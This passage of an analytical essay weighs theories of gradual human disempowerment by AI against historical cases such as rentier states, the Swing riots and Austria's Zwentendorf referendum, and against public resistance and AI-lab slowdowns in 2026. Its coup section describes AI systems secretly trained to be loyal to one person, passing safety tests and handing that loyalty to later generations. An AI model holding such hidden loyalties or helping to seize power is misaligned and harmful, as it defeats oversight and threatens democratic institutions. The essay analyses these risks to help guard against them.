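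The study shows that technology can create a state's need for its people and later remove it, but it is about the size of armies and does not test whether soldiers gained political rights. During the Vietnam War, Americans who wanted to lower the voting age argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and a constitutional amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote in 1971. The United States ended conscription two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Other democracies that ended conscription did not take the vote away from anyone either. This counts against the idea that people lose their rights as soon as the state stops needing them. However, these governments still needed their citizens' taxes and work, so they had lost only one of several reasons to listen to them.

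Mass schooling shows that rulers can need people without giving them any say. Kulveit and colleagues treat public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite work by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. Her paper *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) used data on 109 countries over 200 years to show that state-controlled primary schooling began on average almost a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries, most children already had access to primary school when democracy arrived. On average, becoming democratic did little to raise enrolment.

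Autocrats did invest in people they needed, as the theory predicts, but they did so partly to make those people easier to rule, hoping that schools would teach children to obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed. Even there, the need for people's labour brought them schools about two generations before it brought them free elections.

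### Coups that need few people

Rulers and would-be rulers also need other people to help them seize power. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders, citizens blocked the way, and within hours 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the citizens' resistance and the troops' passivity.

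Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal. Military robots, for example, could then pass every safety test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until nobody could stop them. Secret loyalties would be especially dangerous if AI systems did most AI research, because each generation could pass its loyalty on to the next.

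A plot with fewer conspirators would also be easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2 percent chance of giving it away. With 200 people, it stays secret less than 2 percent of the time (0.98^200). With five people and many AI agents, it stays secret about 90 percent of the time (0.98^5), provided no agent gives it away.

This argument depends on two claims. The first is a forecast that AI will be able to do the work of soldiers, officials and planners. The second is that coups often fail, or never begin, because too many of these people might refuse to take part. If AI cannot replace them, plotters still have to win them over. If refusals seldom matter, replacing the people who might refuse would not make coups much more likely.

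The institutional claim is sound but easy to overstate. Some successful coups have started with a few hundred soldiers while everybody else waited to see who would win. Plotters therefore need few active helpers, but they need many others not to resist. AI would also have to deal with that resistance, by persuasion, surveillance or force. But it would not have to be better than people at everything. A sitting president might need only enough reliable machines to surround a parliament. This could happen long before AI took over most jobs, so democracies might face this danger earlier than the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

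Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A legislature with AI as good as the president's, for instance, would have a better chance of noticing a plot.

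Rules of this kind would let a machine refuse orders, as a reluctant soldier might. They can be compatible with preventing an AI takeover. An AI that can refuse orders is harder to control, but it can decline to help without gaining any power to act on its own, and it can still let people switch it off. A bigger weakness is that the safeguards often restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. For example, a president who plans to stay in office illegally will not want an army of machines that checks whether orders are lawful.

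### How far the oil comparison applies

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, expect states funded by AI taxes to behave like rentier states. Yet they propose such a tax, a percentage charge on what people pay to use AI models, because governments would otherwise run short of money as wages shrank. They want it introduced early, while governments still have reason to care what citizens need. Their plan therefore depends on voters attaching strong conditions to the money before losing their leverage.

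The comparison with oil probably understates the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people to run and defend them. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and a large, well-equipped army. But strikes by oil workers stopped exports in late 1978, and his government fell in February 1979 when the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. With automated oil fields and an automated army, he might have stayed in power. Some rulers already rely less on their own people by hiring outsiders, who have fewer ties to the population. Bahrain recruits many of its police abroad, and in 2011 it called in Saudi troops during mass protests. AI could reduce any government's reliance on its population in a similar way, at lower cost.

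Oil also runs out or loses its value, and Andersen and colleagues' hopeful results come from countries whose production had peaked. Income from AI might keep growing, so a ruler who relied on it would have no reason to expect a crisis that forced him to bargain.

Other differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. Oil revenue became a problem when governments took it from private companies, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems today. A government that wants the money has to tax or seize it, and the owners may be able to move their business to another country. Wiens and colleagues base their theory on this kind of bargaining, in which rulers accept limits on their power to win the cooperation of people who could take their assets elsewhere. But a bargain with the owners of data centres would not necessarily help anyone else, since even early parliaments answered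 mainly to people with property.

Democracy has survived in Norway and Botswana despite their resource wealth, and Ross found that new oil did least harm in richer countries. This is reassuring because most of the countries that lead in AI, though not China, are rich and already have elections, courts and legislatures. However, those institutions work because people carry out their decisions. Norway's police, judges and tax inspectors are human, and a prime minister who ignored an election would need their help. The record of these democracies is therefore good evidence about governments that replace their citizens' taxes with other revenue, but poor evidence about governments that also replace their officials and soldiers with AI.

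### How much labour AI has displaced so far

By late 2026, governments still needed nearly everyone they had needed before ChatGPT. Gallup found that most American employees did not use AI every day, and using AI at work is very different from losing a job to it. Irwin, Wu and Barez are worried about unemployment, but they accept that it is still uncertain whether AI will cause large-scale job losses.

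The clearest early sign is a fall in employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while experienced workers kept their jobs. Part of the fall may have other causes, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. In any case, graduates who cannot find work as programmers may find other jobs, which the state can also tax.

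Armies still need people too. In the war in Ukraine, drones took over much of the killing, but both sides still had to find hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The theory is therefore largely untested for AI, and citizens still have the leverage that the theory says they could lose. A legislature that wants strict rules for automated police can pass them now, when a president who wanted to defy it would still have to persuade human officers to help.

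## Whether societies resist, and whether it changes the outcome

People who still have leverage over companies and governments may use it before they lose it. Jedlička argued in August 2026 that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this possibility and treat the public as "relatively static onlookers".

He objects that all the feedback in these accounts strengthens the trend. They leave out feedback that would weaken it, such as layoffs causing strikes that lead to limits on automation.

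Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it, and they expect such efforts to fail. Jedlička objects that they deal with conflict only in passing and assume that police with advanced AI would contain any revolt. This is a little unfair, since they do consider resistance. The disagreement is mostly about whether it would work.

### How opposition could form

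Jedlička starts with how people interpret a technology. They react to what they believe about it, whether or not it is true. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Voters may likewise turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs that had another cause. But beliefs can also hasten what people fear, as when students stop training for a profession they expect AI to take over.

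Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. He sees early signs of opposition in activists' hunger strikes in San Francisco and London in 2025, attempts to spoil AI training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers stopped work for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals like these writers, who may find it easier to organise than earlier displaced workers did.

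Early decisions, such as the choice of a railway gauge, can be hard to reverse. A company that lets people download a model cannot recall the copies, and rules it trains into one model may persist in later ones. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong employment protection, which might soften the effect of job losses, while China's Communist Party can restrict both the use of AI and what people say about it. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

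Finally, people form attachments to AI. In an experiment Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such companions might defend them politically. Others might feel that AI was restricting their freedom and fight to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička gives no way of telling which response would prevail. His mechanisms make a smooth decline less likely but are compatible with almost any other course of events.

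### The social singularity

Jedlička thinks social upheaval could come before any technical breakthrough in AI, such as an intelligence explosion. Most writers on the singularity assume the breakthrough will come first. In a social singularity, people act as if the breakthrough were already under way or inevitable, and their reaction is strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. Protests or regulatory delays that don't have this effect do not count.

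A forecast of superintelligence could alarm people into stopping the research, which would make the forecast wrong. Jedlička does not claim this will happen. People might ignore the warnings, and a failed revolt might strengthen those already in charge.

So far, the expectation of very capable AI has also helped speed up its development. In November 2026, investors paid $81 billion for shares in Anthropic's public offering, the largest such sale on record. Jedlička accepts that anticipation can accelerate AI as well as restrain it, but he doesn't say how large a change would count as a social singularity. A reasonable test is whether the reaction noticeably changes when a technology arrives, how it works or who may use it.

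### Breaking machines

English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines in 1811. Parliament made this a capital crime the following year, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later, so the Luddites did not prevent mechanisation.

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines, are better documented. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspapers and farming surveys to locate threshing machines and compares their locations with those of more than 3,000 incidents. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of parishes without one.

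Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether threshing machines caused riots, because a direct comparison could mislead. Poverty, for instance, might have affected both the purchase of machines and the number of riots, and some farmers may have avoided buying a machine because they feared trouble. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and far fewer riots. Before 1830, when there were fewer machines, soil had made no clear difference to unrest. This is good evidence that the machines caused riots.

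The size of the effect is less certain. The comparison based on soil implies about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine, while a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. One reason for the gap is that the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had published advertisements mentioning one. If that is typical, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and the soil-based estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine.

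Whether labourers could find other work also seems to have mattered. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because labourers could leave for work in the towns. The riots therefore suggest that displaced workers would be especially likely to resist if AI also took the jobs they would otherwise move into, which is awkward for the theory of gradual disempowerment.

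The riots may have slowed mechanisation. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017, revised 2019), a working paper by the same economists, reports that over the next two decades, parishes at an average distance from the riots adopted 42 percent more threshing and mowing machines than parishes where riots had occurred. The more distant parishes also had a third more inventors who registered patents in the first ten years. These results are based on distance from the riots, not soil, so other differences between the places could explain them. They do not appear in the text of the article published in 2020.

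Even if the riots caused the delay, steam-powered threshing was common by the later nineteenth century. A twenty-year delay still mattered a great deal to a labourer who needed winter work. But the government sent in the army, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death, though the courts spared most.

### A nuclear plant that never opened

Austria began building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. The plant was ready in 1978, but protests had spread and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum on whether to open it. On 5 November, 50.5 percent voted no. Parliament banned nuclear power generation the next month, and the plant has never produced electricity.

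The Austrians could vote, unlike most of the farm labourers of 1830, and they had only one plant to stop. A single decision by a government that respected the result of the vote was enough to stop Zwentendorf. The rioters of 1830 had to frighten thousands of farmers separately, and any of those farmers could buy another machine once the soldiers arrived.

Austria also lost fairly little by refusing to open the plant. It had already paid for the plant, but it had plenty of hydroelectric power and could burn coal or import electricity. Going without a reactor would not let a rival country overtake it. No household or factory depended on the plant yet, because it had not opened.

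Luck also played a part. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed and won the next election. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came less than five months after the vote, and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 ended any serious prospect of reopening the question.

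The vote decided Austria's own policy, but its neighbours went on building reactors near its borders. AI could present a similar difficulty, because a country that refuses to build it may still be affected by what others build. A large data centre resembles Zwentendorf in that it is expensive, visible and needs permission, while a model that anyone can download is closer to the threshing machine.

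### Opposition to AI in late 2026

By late 2026, many Americans wanted AI to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But answering a survey takes little effort, and more than half of American employees use AI at work.

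There are signs of organisation too. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how anger over data centres merged with fear of uncontrollable AI after the attack on Hugging Face. Many on the left had distrusted safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, and Sun had not been sure the two groups would ever join forces. By September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson were on the same side. This closely resembles the mobilisation Jedlička describes, and an incident nobody had planned did a lot to bring it about.

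Some institutions have refused AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A school district can do this because it is unlikely to lose many students to a rival that allows chatbots. However, students can still use AI at home, and the bans do not affect what companies develop.

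California's lawsuit could affect development more directly. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, other companies will have reason to fear similar suits, and spending more on safety will put a company at less of a disadvantage. But such cases can take years, and the companies will release many more models in that time.

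### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. He still considered a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

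*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose its position. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two claims are compatible. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue during the pause, so AI research as a whole loses very little time.

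Outsiders cannot check the six-week delay because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The company had also told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The post does accept that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

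It is also unclear how much the public influenced the decision, and Anthropic's own staff may have mattered more. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that many employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

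A gain of two or three days is too small to count as a social singularity. Based on the AI Futures Project's figures, a rule binding every company, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models, would gain about two months.

### Whether those who hold back lose

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their theory predicts restraint on this scale. They write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." An AI company that slows down may lose customers and researchers to one that carries on, and its rivals' models will be no safer.

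Critch's company boards faced the same problem, since none of them could slow down alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the AI companies know they are in one. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already said that a pause would last only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company was sincere. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that when Anthropic races to the lead to set a good example, it also gives its rivals a reason to race.

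A country that slows its development of a technology may lose less ground to rivals than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Chinese companies would therefore lose some of their speed if American companies slowed down. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. Limits on research itself would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

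These estimates are rough, and they don't apply to an American company that slows down alone, because its closest rivals are other American companies. But they suggest that the United States could impose a moderate slowdown on all its companies without first reaching agreement with China. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore more convincing about voluntary restraint by single companies than about national laws, at least while the United States is ahead.

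They also think protest could stop working. The government's slow response let the Swing riots spread across 45 counties. A state with advanced AI might predict such unrest and break it up before it grew, and automated forces would carry out an order to do so without hesitation. A referendum like Austria's needs no force, but it works only if the government honours the result.

### Resisting before the harm arrives

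The farm labourers rioted after machines had begun to take their work, whereas Hollywood's writers won their terms while studios still depended on them. If people resist AI only once it has begun to take their work, Kulveit and colleagues could be right even if the resistance is fierce. The unemployed would have the strongest reasons to fight, but employers would no longer need them, and the police might not need human officers.

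Jedlička would be right if enough people acted on what they expected, as Austrians did when they rejected a plant that had not yet harmed anyone. They would have the best chance if they focused on the few companies and data centres that the most advanced AI requires, and if the resulting rules also applied to competitors. They might still fail if the technology had already spread in downloadable form, or if the country that held back was not in the lead.

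Jedlička admits that the timing and character of such a reaction "remain difficult to predict". He thinks society might undergo gradual disempowerment for years before unrest suddenly broke out. This makes his theory hard to test, since a long period of calm would not count against it. He leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive.

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Jedlička cites, explains part of the difficulty. In the model, 100 people stand in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else to start, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person's action brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone. A pollster who surveyed both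 crowds beforehand would have found almost no difference between them.
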